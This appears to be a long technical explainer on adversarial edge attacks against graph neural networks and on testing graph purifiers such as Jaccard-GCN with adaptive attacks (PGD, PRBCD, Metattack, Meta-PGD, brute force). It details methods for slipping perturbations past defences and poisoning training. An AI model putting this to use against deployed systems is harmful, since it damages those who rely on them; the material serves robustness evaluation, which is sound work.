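# Testing graph purifiers against attackers who know the defence

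## What a graph purifier does and what an informed attacker changes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as scientific papers that cite one another. It classifies an item using both the item's own features and those of its neighbours. Using the neighbours usually helps, but it also means that an attacker who can add or remove a few links can change the model's answer about an item without changing the item's own features. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections with several high-credit customers to get past a credit-scoring system.

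A graph purifier defends against this kind of tampering by removing or weakening links that look suspicious before the graph reaches the classifier. It seems to work much better against attackers who don't know about it, because they waste effort on links that it deletes. An attacker who knows how the purifier works can plan the attack to avoid this.

### Node classification and the GCN

Researchers mostly test these models on citation graphs. Cora, a standard one, contains 2,708 machine-learning papers in seven classes, including neural networks, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms (*Graph Signal Processing*, 2020). Each paper has a list of features recording which keywords it contains, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. The task is node classification, which here means predicting each paper's class. In the version that *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph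 Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) made popular, the model receives every paper and citation but the labels of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and has to predict the rest.

Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of keywords per node. A classifier $f(A, X)$ gives each node a score for every class.

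Kipf and Welling's own model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the baseline in nearly everything that follows. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Here $\tilde A$ is $A$ with a link added from every node to itself, $\tilde D$ holds the resulting degrees ($\tilde d_i$ is the number of links at node $i$), $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Each layer takes roughly an average over a node and its neighbours, then transforms it. Neighbour $j$ enters node $i$'s sum with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$. With two layers, the usual number, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it.

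One false citation can supply nearly a fifth of what the layer computes about a paper. If a paper has three neighbours, each of which also has three, then every degree is 4 counting self-links, and the paper and each neighbour enter the sum with weight 1/4. If an attacker then links the paper to one from an unrelated field that also had three neighbours, the unrelated paper enters with weight 1/5, which is about 19% of the new total weight.

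Averaging helps because connected nodes tend to share a class, a property called homophily. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) used copies of Cora ML (a close relative of Cora) and Citeseer in which 80% and 74% of edges, respectively, join papers of the same class. An attacker can undo this benefit with relatively few edge changes. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) measured an undefended GCN's accuracy at 79.4% on the clean Cora graph. A gradient-based attack called PRBCD reduced it to 60.1% with a budget of 10%, calculated from the degrees of the test nodes, and to 29.3% with a budget of 50%.

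### The purifier

Write $P$ for the purifier. The defended model is then

$$f(P(A), X),$$

that is, the ordinary classifier applied to a cleaned graph. (Most purifiers use $X$ as well when they judge an edge; the notation leaves that out.) The output $P(A)$ may be a plain graph with some edges missing, or a matrix of weights in which doubtful edges count for less. An ideal purifier would turn any tampered graph $A'$ back into $A$ and leave a clean graph alone.

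Real purifiers have to infer from clues which edges an attacker changed. Attackers tend to join nodes that have little in common, so one old method, which still appears in new versions, is to delete edges between dissimilar nodes. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes a version that uses a language model to represent each node as an embedding, a list of numbers, and deletes every edge whose two ends have a cosine similarity below a threshold. Other purifiers rebuild the whole adjacency matrix from its dominant patterns or train a separate network to judge edges. Lee and Park find purifiers attractive because they handle robustness separately from the classifier, which handles accuracy, and because the same purifier can in principle be used with many classifiers.

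Purifying a graph can reduce a model's accuracy because the clues used to find false edges are fallible, so some genuine edges are removed too. In *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025), pruning 20% of the edges of an untouched Citeseer graph lowered a GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. Lee and Park compared three earlier purifiers with a plain GCN on clean Citeseer and found accuracy losses of 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points.

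### What the attacker may change, when, and with what knowledge

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can do. For edge attacks it starts with a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of edges the attacker may add or delete. The permitted graphs are

$$\Phi(A) = \{A' : \|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta\},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. The 2 is there because each edge occupies two entries of a symmetric matrix. On Cora ML, with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, a budget of 5% allows 253 changes. The attacker can place them anywhere among some 3.1 million pairs of nodes.

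Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes it after the model has trained on the clean version, and the model's parameters stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes it before training, so the model also learns from corrupted data. Mujkanovic and colleagues consider evasion easier for the attacker, because a poisoner has to predict how the changes will affect training.

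Attacks also differ in their aim. A global attack is meant to lower accuracy over the whole test set with one altered graph, while a local attack is meant to get one chosen node misclassified. The budget for a local attack is usually a share of the chosen node's degree, so at 70% the attacker can make seven changes if the node has ten neighbours.

Jin and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have everything including the model's parameters, from gray-box attackers, who have the training data and labels but not the parameters, and black-box attackers, who have neither the parameters nor the labels but can see the graph and query the model. These categories don't specify whether the attacker knows about the *purifier*, which is the most important knowledge to consider when testing a defence. An attacker may have the complete graph, all the labels and the exact weights of an undefended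 GCN, and still know little about the system actually in use.

### Two attackers, two objectives

An attack is non-adaptive if the attacker computes it without regard to the defence. The usual procedure is to take a surrogate model $g$, normally an undefended GCN, and solve

$$A'_{\text{non}} = \arg\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell\big(g(A', X),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ holds the true labels and $\ell$ is a loss that is meant to be large when the predictions are bad. The tester then feeds $A'_{\text{non}}$ to the defended model and records its accuracy. The purifier plays a part only in that final step.

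An adaptive attacker puts the defended model inside the optimisation:

$$A'_{\text{ad}} = \arg\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell\big(f(P(A'), X),\, y\big).$$

In a poisoning attack, the parameters of $f$ also depend on $A'$, because $f$ is trained on the purified version of the poisoned graph. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), which proposes its own purifier, defines the informed attacker's goal as getting the changes past purification and maximizing the classification loss after it.

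A non-adaptive attacker targeting a plain GCN tends to use its budget on edges between very different nodes, since those harm a plain GCN the most. A similarity filter deletes such edges. If it catches all of them and the attacker added nothing else, $P(A'_{\text{non}})$ is nearly the same graph as $P(A)$ and accuracy hardly changes. The test then shows only that the filter removes the edges picked by one attack on another model, not that other edges would be harmless.

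### Three ways past a purifier

The most direct approach is to optimise through the purifier. If $P$ is differentiable, the attacker can use the chain rule to compute how each possible edge change affects the final loss after cleaning, then apply ordinary gradient methods. Many purifiers are not differentiable. A rule that deletes an edge below a threshold has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, and Lee and Park note that such discrete steps prevent direct gradient-based attacks on several earlier purifiers. This blocks one search method, but it is little evidence that no damaging graphs exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked image classifiers with the same structure, $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the preprocessor that cleans the input and $f$ is the classifier. They ran the real preprocessor forwards and substituted a smooth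 approximation when computing gradients.

An attacker can also evade the purifier without using its gradients, by choosing only changes that it lets through. Against a similarity filter, the attacker adds edges only between nodes whose similarity is above the threshold. The filter keeps all of these edges, so they affect the defended model as they would an undefended one. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this the obvious pitfall of any defence that filters edges by a property found to separate clean edges from adversarial ones. *GPromptShield* (2026) still gives it as the reason most existing graph defences fail against adaptive attacks. The restriction can weaken the attack, because the permitted edges may be less harmful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, tested it with their own edge detector and found the resulting attacks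 much weaker, even on a GCN with no defence. They suspect a general trade-off between how much damage an edge does and how well it evades detection. The strength of any such trade-off has to be measured separately for each purifier.

The attacker's remaining option is to make the purifier delete useful edges. The budget limits how many edges the attacker flips in $A$, but not how far $P(A')$ may end up from $P(A)$. Suppose a purifier scores an edge by comparing summaries of the neighbourhoods at its two ends. Attaching two unrelated papers to a node shifts that node's summary, and some of its genuine citations may then fall below the threshold. The purifier would delete them without using any more of the attacker's budget. This can work only if the decision on one edge depends on other edges. A filter that compares only the fixed features of two papers is immune, so long as the attacker cannot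 alter features. This is an argument from the definition of $P$, not an experimental result, but the losses on clean Citeseer make the premise plausible, since untargeted deletion already loses a few points and an attacker would aim for the edges that matter most.

### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

The quantity a defender would like to know is the accuracy on the worst permitted graph,

$$R(\Delta) = \min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \text{accuracy of } f(P(A'), X).$$

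An attack produces one member of $\Phi(A)$. Accuracy on one member cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them, so every attack, however clever, gives a figure at or above $R(\Delta)$. It is an upper bound on robustness. Nobody finds the minimum by trying everything, given the number of ways to choose 253 pairs out of 3.1 million. (A certificate, where one exists, is a proof that bounds $R(\Delta)$ from below.)

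A badly tuned attack, or one aimed at the wrong model, can make a defence look stronger than it is but never weaker. Adaptive attacks also give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy because their search is imperfect, but they do target the defended model. It is therefore sensible to run many attacks, including transferred ones, and keep the lowest accuracy at each budget, as Mujkanovic and colleagues do.

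Non-adaptive attacks also distort comparisons with an undefended baseline. In one of Lee and Park's tests on Citeseer, with a budget of 25%, the undefended GCN scored 40.0% and Jaccard-GCN, a purifier that deletes edges between papers with dissimilar keywords, scored 50.4%. Lee and Park, who label the test non-adaptive, computed the attack on the undefended GCN, so it was tailored to the baseline but not to the purifier. The 10-point lead may come partly from real resistance and partly from this mismatch, and we can't tell how much comes from each using the two scores alone.

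Mujkanovic and colleagues grant that transferred attacks matter for security because real attackers seldom know everything about a system. Testing with a transferred attack does measure how the defence fares against that attack, but reading the result as worst-case robustness is misleading.

Researchers on image classification learned this over several years. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated images. One of them caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it, but attacks aimed at it succeeded every time. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on unusable gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues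 (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen they studied, because the original tests had not fitted the attack closely enough to the defence. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Graph researchers took up such testing later. When Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 proposals for robust graph networks, they found that virtually none had faced an attacker who knew the defence.

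## How an adaptive attack on a graph defence is built

An attacker who knows the defence still has to find a damaging graph among a huge number of permitted ones, and a careless search can miss it. After attacking seven defences, Mujkanovic and colleagues described their method in six steps.

1. Understand how the defence works. A filter that deletes edges, an extra term in the training loss and a new way of averaging neighbours each call for a different attack. If the defender has added a loss term to encourage robustness, for instance, the attacker can put the same term into the attack's objective to cancel its influence.
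2. Probe for obvious weaknesses. The tester tries graphs that already fooled a similar model, or an attack that needs no gradients. These tests take little work to set up, and they give a yardstick for later: a gradient attack that does worse than a crude search probably has faulty gradients.
3. Launch a gradient attack on the complete defended model. A gradient ranks all the candidate edges in one calculation. Mujkanovic and colleagues start with a cheap attack to get a prototype working, then move to stronger ones.
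4. Repair the gradients. Many defences contain operations whose gradients are zero, enormous or wrong, and these can ruin the search.
5. Adjust the attack loss. The loss that suits training is often a poor measure of how well an attack is going.
6. Tune the attack. A poor learning rate or too few steps can make a breakable defence look strong.

Building a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN, the keyword filter from the previous section, but three days for SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified approximation.

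Understanding a defence includes knowing what data it was trained on. In the usual evasion test, the model has already been trained on the whole clean graph, including the test nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, pointed out that a defence could store that graph and substitute it for any graph it receives later. Then $P(A') = A$ for every $A'$, and no attack lowers its accuracy, although the defence is useless as soon as the graph changes for legitimate reasons. They avoid the problem by leaving the validation and test nodes out of the training graph, which is called the inductive setting.

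### Ranking edges and picking the best

The fast gradient attack is the simplest gradient method. The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to every entry of the clean adjacency matrix. A positive slope at a missing edge suggests that adding the edge would raise the loss, and a negative slope at an existing edge suggests that deleting it would. The attacker ranks the candidates and flips the best ones together, up to the budget.

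This method takes one gradient calculation, so it is good for prototypes. However, the slopes describe tiny changes to the clean graph, while the attack flips whole edges, whose effects interact. Suppose ten of the top-ranked edges attach to the same paper. Two of them may be enough to get it misclassified, and the other eight are wasted because the attacker never recomputes the ranking. In the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, the method was weak against every defence except SVD-GCN.

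Nettack, a local attack from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), does recompute after each flip. It makes this affordable by using a simpler surrogate. Removing the non-linear function between the two layers of a GCN leaves class scores of $\hat A^2 X W$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ and $W$ is the product of the two weight matrices. For a target node $v$ whose original class is $c_0$, the attacker maximises

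$$\max_{c \neq c_0} \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_{vc} - \big[\hat A^2 X W\big]_{vc_0}.$$

This loss is the negative of the margin, so it becomes positive when the surrogate misclassifies the node. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a loop in which the attacker scores each candidate change by the loss it would produce, applies the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. Nettack can alter features as well as edges, but edge changes affect the loss more. The attack also needs fewer changes when it alters edges attached to the target node rather than edges attached to other nodes.

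According to Jin and colleagues, the original version only considers changes that preserve the distribution of node degrees and how features occur together. Mujkanovic and colleagues drop the degree condition. They argue that it has no clear relation to any one node's class, and that earlier work found it barely weakens gradient-based attackers.

Nettack's linear surrogate contains no purifier, so the attack is non-adaptive unless someone changes it. Many of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested held up well against standard Nettack. Giving the surrogate the defended model's own weights rarely strengthened the attack. When they instead made Nettack account for which edges the purifier would keep, it became much stronger.

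Their own greedy brute force attack does without a surrogate altogether. For one target node, it works like this:

1. List every possible edge flip that touches the target or one of its neighbours.
2. Apply each flip on its own, run the real defended model on the result, and record the attack loss.
3. Keep the flip that gives the highest loss.
4. Stop if the model now misclassifies the target or the budget has run out. Otherwise start again from the changed graph.

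The attacker needs only the model's outputs, so broken gradients don't matter and the attack is automatically adaptive for any defence. Evolutionary search, which appears later with the EvA attack, has the same advantage. The attack requires a great many model runs. For a paper with four neighbours in Cora ML, there are about 12,400 flips to try for each edge the attacker changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues skipped one defence, Soft-Median-GDC, because running it that often took too much computation. The search can also miss two edges that do harm only together, because it tests each flip separately.

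### Projected gradient descent

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapted PGD to edge attacks. PGD lets the attacker revise earlier choices, but it works in small gradient steps, and an edge can only be present or absent. The attacker therefore gives every pair of nodes a flip probability $s_i$ between 0 and 1, starting at or near 0, and runs the model on a weighted graph. A missing edge with a flip probability of 0.3 gets weight 0.3, and an existing edge with the same probability gets weight 0.7.

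Each round has two parts. The attacker first moves all the probabilities a small step in the direction that raises the attack loss. The new values usually add up to more than the budget, so the attacker then projects them, which means replacing them with the nearest set of values that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most $\Delta$. If clipping the values $a$ to that range already satisfies the budget, nothing more is needed. Otherwise the answer is

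$$s_i = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(a_i - \mu), \qquad \text{with } \mu > 0 \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i s_i = \Delta.$$

Suppose that four candidate edges have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 after a gradient step, and the budget is 2. The probabilities sum to 2.6, which is 0.6 over the budget, so the projection subtracts $\mu = 0.6/4 = 0.15$ from each, leaving 0.75, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.15. The edges keep their ranking, and the expected number of flips is exactly 2. Subtracting $\mu$ would make the millions of other candidates at zero negative, so they are clipped back to zero. On a real graph, some positive values also reach zero before the sum falls to the budget, so the attacker finds $\mu$ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

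After the last round, the attacker has to turn the probabilities into a graph. Xu and colleagues flip each edge with its probability, repeat this many times, discard any graph that exceeds the budget, and keep the one with the best attack loss. In the example, about 29% of draws flip three or four edges, so the attacker discards them. Another 23% flip only the first two edges.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses the graph with the $\Delta$ most probable flips as the first candidate, so there is always at least one valid graph. Drawing others is still worthwhile because the two most probable edges need not be the best pair. Both might attach to the same paper when one is enough to misclassify it. Mujkanovic and colleagues draw 100 graphs that all obey the budget.

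The weak point is the gap between the weighted graph and the final one. During the search, the model receives edges with weights like 0.45, but in the final graph each edge must be either present or absent. An attack that looks strong on the weighted graph may therefore be much less effective on the final one. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this gap, which is also the reason for comparing the final candidates as unweighted graphs.

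### Larger graphs and limits per node

PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. According to Geisler and colleagues, an attack of this kind on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, needs about 20 GB. A full adjacency matrix for the arXiv citation graph, which has about 169,000 papers, would alone take 115 GB.

Geisler and colleagues' PRBCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) avoids this by working on one random block of candidate edges at a time. The attacker takes a gradient step and projects as in PGD, but only within the block, then replaces candidates whose probability has fallen to zero with new random ones. If more than half of the block is still above zero, the attacker replaces the half with the lowest probabilities anyway. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops adding candidates and fine-tunes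 the probabilities of those that remain.

When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked the arXiv graph, they used blocks of a million edges and 200 rounds of resampling, which covers at most about 200 million of the 14 billion node pairs, or under 1.5%. The attack still worked, which suggests that harmful edges are plentiful. On small graphs, where both methods fit in memory, Geisler and colleagues found PRBCD about as strong as ordinary PGD. They also offer a greedy version that flips the edges with the largest gradients in each block outright. It needs even less memory, but it rarely reverses a flip, and they warn that this matters particularly in adaptive attacks.

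A global budget allows the attacker to concentrate changes on a few nodes. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora ML with PRBCD and found that most of the successfully attacked nodes had received more edge changes than they had neighbours. Whether the model is wrong about such a node is debatable, because an attacker who replaces all of a paper's citations also changes the evidence about its subject.

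Their variant LRBCD adds a budget for each node, usually half its number of neighbours, rounded down, so the attacker can't change any edges of a paper with a single neighbour. It is still a global attack. It differs from PRBCD in the projection. PRBCD subtracts one constant from every candidate, which can't enforce thousands of separate limits, so the LRBCD attacker sorts the candidates by value and accepts them from the top for as long as the global budget and the budgets of both nodes last.

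LRBCD's extra limits leave fewer permitted graphs, and accuracy under attack is higher. On Citeseer, with a budget of 25% calculated from the degrees of the test nodes, an undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 38.0% under PRBCD but only to 45.3% under LRBCD. A defence tested with one attack therefore can't be compared with a baseline tested with the other.

### Attacking the training

The easy way to poison a graph is to build an evasion attack against a model trained on clean data, then train a new model on the resulting graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the attacker can nearly always do better by computing gradients through the training process.

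Training by plain gradient descent is a chain of small updates. After $T$ of them, the parameters are

$$\theta_T(A') = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_{k-1}}(P(A'), X),\, y\big),$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the starting parameters and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every term in the sum depends on the altered graph $A'$. If the attacker keeps a record of all the updates, the chain rule gives the effect of each edge on the final trained model. This is the meta-gradient.

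In Metattack, Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann's 2019 method, the attacker trains the model, computes the meta-gradient, flips the single highest-ranked edge, and trains again from the start. On Cora ML, 253 flips would take 253 training runs. Zügner and Günnemann reported that a few training steps per run are enough for an effective attack, which reduces the computation. An early flip stays in place even if later ones make it pointless.

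Meta-PGD, which Mujkanovic and colleagues introduced, combines the meta-gradient with the flip probabilities of PGD:

1. Start with a flip probability for every pair of nodes, either all zero or copied from an earlier attack.
2. Train the defended model from scratch on the weighted graph and record every update.
3. Compute the attack loss of the trained model and trace its gradient back through all the updates to the flip probabilities.
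4. Move the probabilities along that gradient and project them onto the budget.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Draw graphs from the final probabilities and keep the one within budget that has the highest attack loss.

Meta-PGD lets the attacker lower the probability of an edge flip that looked good at first, which Metattack doesn't allow. It was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, so *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses PRBCD instead of PGD.

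### What the attacker should maximise

Accuracy jumps when a node's classification changes from right to wrong, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker needs a smooth substitute. Most earlier attackers used the training loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class.

Cross-entropy can rank attacks wrongly even when there is only one target. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first is correct, the prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore prefer the failed attack. The margin avoids this problem because it is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong. For local attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues minimise the margin, measuring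 it on the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities.

A global attacker has a further problem, because thousands of nodes share one budget. What matters then is how strongly the loss rewards the attacker for lowering each node's margin. For two classes and a margin of $m$, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the plain margin loss is $-m$. The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, is $-m$ for correctly classified nodes and 0 for the rest. Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh-margin loss, $\tanh(-m)$, whose slope has size $1 - \tanh^2(m)$. The slopes come out as follows:

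| Margin of the node | Cross-entropy | Plain margin | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (badly misclassified) | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| −0.2 (just misclassified) | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 (barely correct) | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 (safely correct) | 0.007 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy puts more than twice as much effort into a node that the model already gets badly wrong as into one that is close to being misclassified. Attacking the first node further raises the loss without lowering accuracy. Geisler and colleagues saw this in several runs with a budget of 1% of edges, where accuracy dipped in the first rounds and then recovered almost to its clean level while the cross-entropy kept rising.

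The tanh-margin reverses the priorities. Its slope is about 0.96 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.0002 at a margin of −5, so a barely correct node counts about 5,000 times as much as a badly misclassified one. Safely correct nodes also get very little weight, which makes sense on a small budget because changing their predictions would take many edge changes.

An attack loss can also ignore misclassified nodes completely, as the Carlini–Wagner loss does. Geisler and colleagues tested a masked cross-entropy that counts only correctly classified nodes. It worked very well for a greedy attack, which never revisits an edge flip it has made. On Cora ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, the greedy attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.1% with the masked loss, compared with 73.6% with ordinary cross-entropy.

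With PGD, the masked loss left accuracy at 73.6%, slightly worse for the attacker than the 72.0% from ordinary cross-entropy. The projection causes this. Once a node is misclassified, its loss has zero slope, so the next gradient step adds nothing to the edges responsible, but the projection still subtracts $\mu$ from them. If $\mu$ were 0.15 each time, an edge at 0.75 would fall to zero after five rounds. The node becomes correctly classified again and the attacker has to flip it back, so it keeps crossing the boundary. The tanh-margin loss still has a slope of 0.96 just past the boundary, so the attacker pushes the node a safe distance beyond it before moving on. With this loss, PGD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 66.2%.

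Mujkanovic and colleagues used either the tanh-margin or the difference between the two highest class probabilities as the loss, and found that these beat the other losses in almost every global attack. The two behave alike because, with two classes, the difference in probabilities equals $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the logit margin.

There are exceptions, though. When Geisler and colleagues transferred their PGD graphs from the GCN to their own defence, Soft-Median-GDC, the graph made with cross-entropy lowered accuracy slightly more (to 74.5%, against 75.8%). They also suspect that attacking the confident nodes first works better when the budget is very large. It therefore makes sense to try more than one loss on a new defence.

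### When the gradients are missing, unstable or misleading

The simplest failure occurs when a purifier deletes edges that score below a threshold, which gives the attacker a zero gradient. Sometimes the zero is correct, because a filter that compares only the fixed features of two papers will delete an edge between dissimilar papers whatever else the attacker does. The attacker is then right to ignore such edges.

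In other cases, an edge has a zero gradient even though adding it would help the attacker. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over a node's neighbours with a smooth version of the median, and weights each neighbour by its distance from that median. It calculates distances only for existing neighbours, so an edge that the attacker might add has no gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues calculated the distance to every node while attacking. They also switched off a preprocessing step that keeps only the 64 largest entries in each row of the matrix. Together, these changes gave every candidate edge a gradient.

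Unstable gradients are too large or erratic to give the attack useful steps. RGCN, which describes each node by a probability distribution instead of a single point, contains the expression $\sqrt{V + \epsilon}$, where $V$ is a variance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The slope of this expression at $V = 0$ is $1/(2\sqrt{\epsilon})$, which equals 5,000 at the standard setting of $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. A meta-gradient passes through many training updates, each of which can contain such a factor. For their meta-gradient attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-2}$, which reduces the slope to 5, and clipped gradients that exceeded a set size.

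A gradient can also be perfectly well behaved and still point the wrong way. One cause is randomness. GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the data, produced a different meta-gradient each time, and the attack made little headway until Mujkanovic and colleagues fixed the random seed. (A purifier that stays random when in use needs averaging instead, a matter for the section on diffusion models.)

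An attack can also fail because it fits one trained model too closely. A poisoned graph built against a single copy of the victim may not work when the victim trains from a different random start. The remedy is to train several copies on the clean graph and pick one at random for each PGD step, so that the attack keeps only changes that hurt most of the copies.

If none of this is enough, the attacker can replace the problematic component with a differentiable substitute. For a purifier $P$, the substitute is a smooth function $Q$ that roughly imitates it. The attacker uses $f(Q(A'), X)$ to search for a graph $A'$, and the tester then measures the accuracy of $f(P(A'), X)$, which uses the original purifier. Mujkanovic and colleagues built such a substitute for the low-rank step of SVD-GCN. Unlike the approximation that Athalye and colleagues used, it replaces the real component in the forward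 calculation as well as in the gradients.

Attacking a modified defence is fair because the substitute only affects which graph the attacker finds. If the intact defence misclassifies nodes on that graph, and the graph is within the budget, the failure is real. A bad substitute only leads the attacker to a less damaging graph. Accuracy measured on $f(Q(A'), X)$, by contrast, would be the accuracy of a model that nobody uses.

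By the same reasoning, an attacker can drop components that make the search harder but barely help the defence. The tester has to restore those too before the final measurement.

### Starting points and settings

Even with good gradients, a search can get stuck on a mediocre graph that no small change improves. It helps to run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed these random restarts to attack Pro-GNN, a defence that learns a cleaner graph during training.

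Starting Meta-PGD with all flip probabilities at zero sometimes caused it to stall. The fix was to start from a graph that had already damaged another model. For Soft-Median-GDC, a graph made to fool an undefended GCN was a good enough start for PGD, but Meta-PGD needed one made to fool Pro-GNN. Meta-PGD also needed a graph made to fool Pro-GNN when attacking GRAND, where the GCN's graph was surprisingly insufficient. The attack is still adaptive because the search from that point on uses the defended model.

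An attack's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Against a plain GCN, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PGD for 200 rounds with a base learning rate of 0.1, and lowered the rate to 0.01 for Meta-PGD. Metattack was one of the two strongest poisoning attacks when the model inside it trained with plain gradient descent, but it did worse than transferring a graph from an evasion attack when that model trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

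No single method was strongest in every setting. PGD nearly always produced the strongest global evasion attack. In global poisoning, Metattack and Meta-PGD were the strongest, with neither consistently ahead. Brute force was usually best for attacking single nodes, but PGD and Nettack were stronger against some defences, especially in poisoning, where all the local attacks were transferred from evasion.

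## Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes: Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard

The simplest purifiers delete edges between nodes that have little in common. They rely on a pattern that *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports in several attacks on GCNs. The attackers added edges more often than they removed them, and mostly linked the target to nodes with different features and labels. In one example from Cora ML, Nettack targeted a paper with three neighbours. It deleted the target's edge to a paper with similar keywords and added edges to two papers that shared no keywords with the target.

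Adding edges between dissimilar nodes makes sense as an attack on a GCN, because a neighbour with completely different keywords distorts the average of the neighbours' features the most. One false edge also affects every feature in that average, while changing one keyword affects only one.

Wu and colleagues first let the GCN learn a weight for every edge. They took a paper that the model had classified correctly with high confidence, and attacked it with Nettack until the model misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. When they retrained on the same attacked graph with learnable edge weights, the model classified the paper correctly again, with a confidence of 0.912. It had learned low weights for most of the edges to dissimilar papers. All of the paper's genuine neighbours shared at least one keyword with it, so every edge to a paper with no shared keywords was false. This suggested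 the shortcut of deleting such edges before training.

### Jaccard-GCN

The resulting purifier is now known as Jaccard-GCN. It measures the similarity of two nodes with the Jaccard index:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{\text{number of keywords that } u \text{ and } v \text{ share}}{\text{number of keywords that at least one of them has}}.$$

Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose Jaccard index is at or below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at 0, so they deleted only edges between papers with no keywords in common.

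Suppose an attacker wants to link a target paper with keywords 1, 2, 3 and 4 to two papers of another class. The first has keywords 5, 6, 7 and 8, so its Jaccard similarity to the target is 0. The second has keywords 4, 5, 6 and 7. It shares one keyword with the target out of seven distinct keywords across both papers, so its similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14. A threshold of 0.01 removes the edge to the first paper but leaves the edge to the second.

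A higher threshold would remove the second edge too, but it would also remove genuine citations. In the Cora ML example above, the genuine neighbour that Nettack cut off had a similarity of 0.113 to the target, less than 1/7.

Replacing the GCN with a plain average shows how much harm surviving edges can do. In this example, the target and its three neighbours each score +1, each inserted neighbour scores −1, and the prediction is correct as long as the average is positive. With $k$ surviving false edges, the average is $(4-k)/(4+k)$. If all five edges in the attacker's budget survive, the average falls to −1/9 and the prediction flips. If the filter deletes all five, the average stays at 1 and the attack has no effect. The same filter can therefore appear fully effective or useless, depending on which edges the attacker chose.

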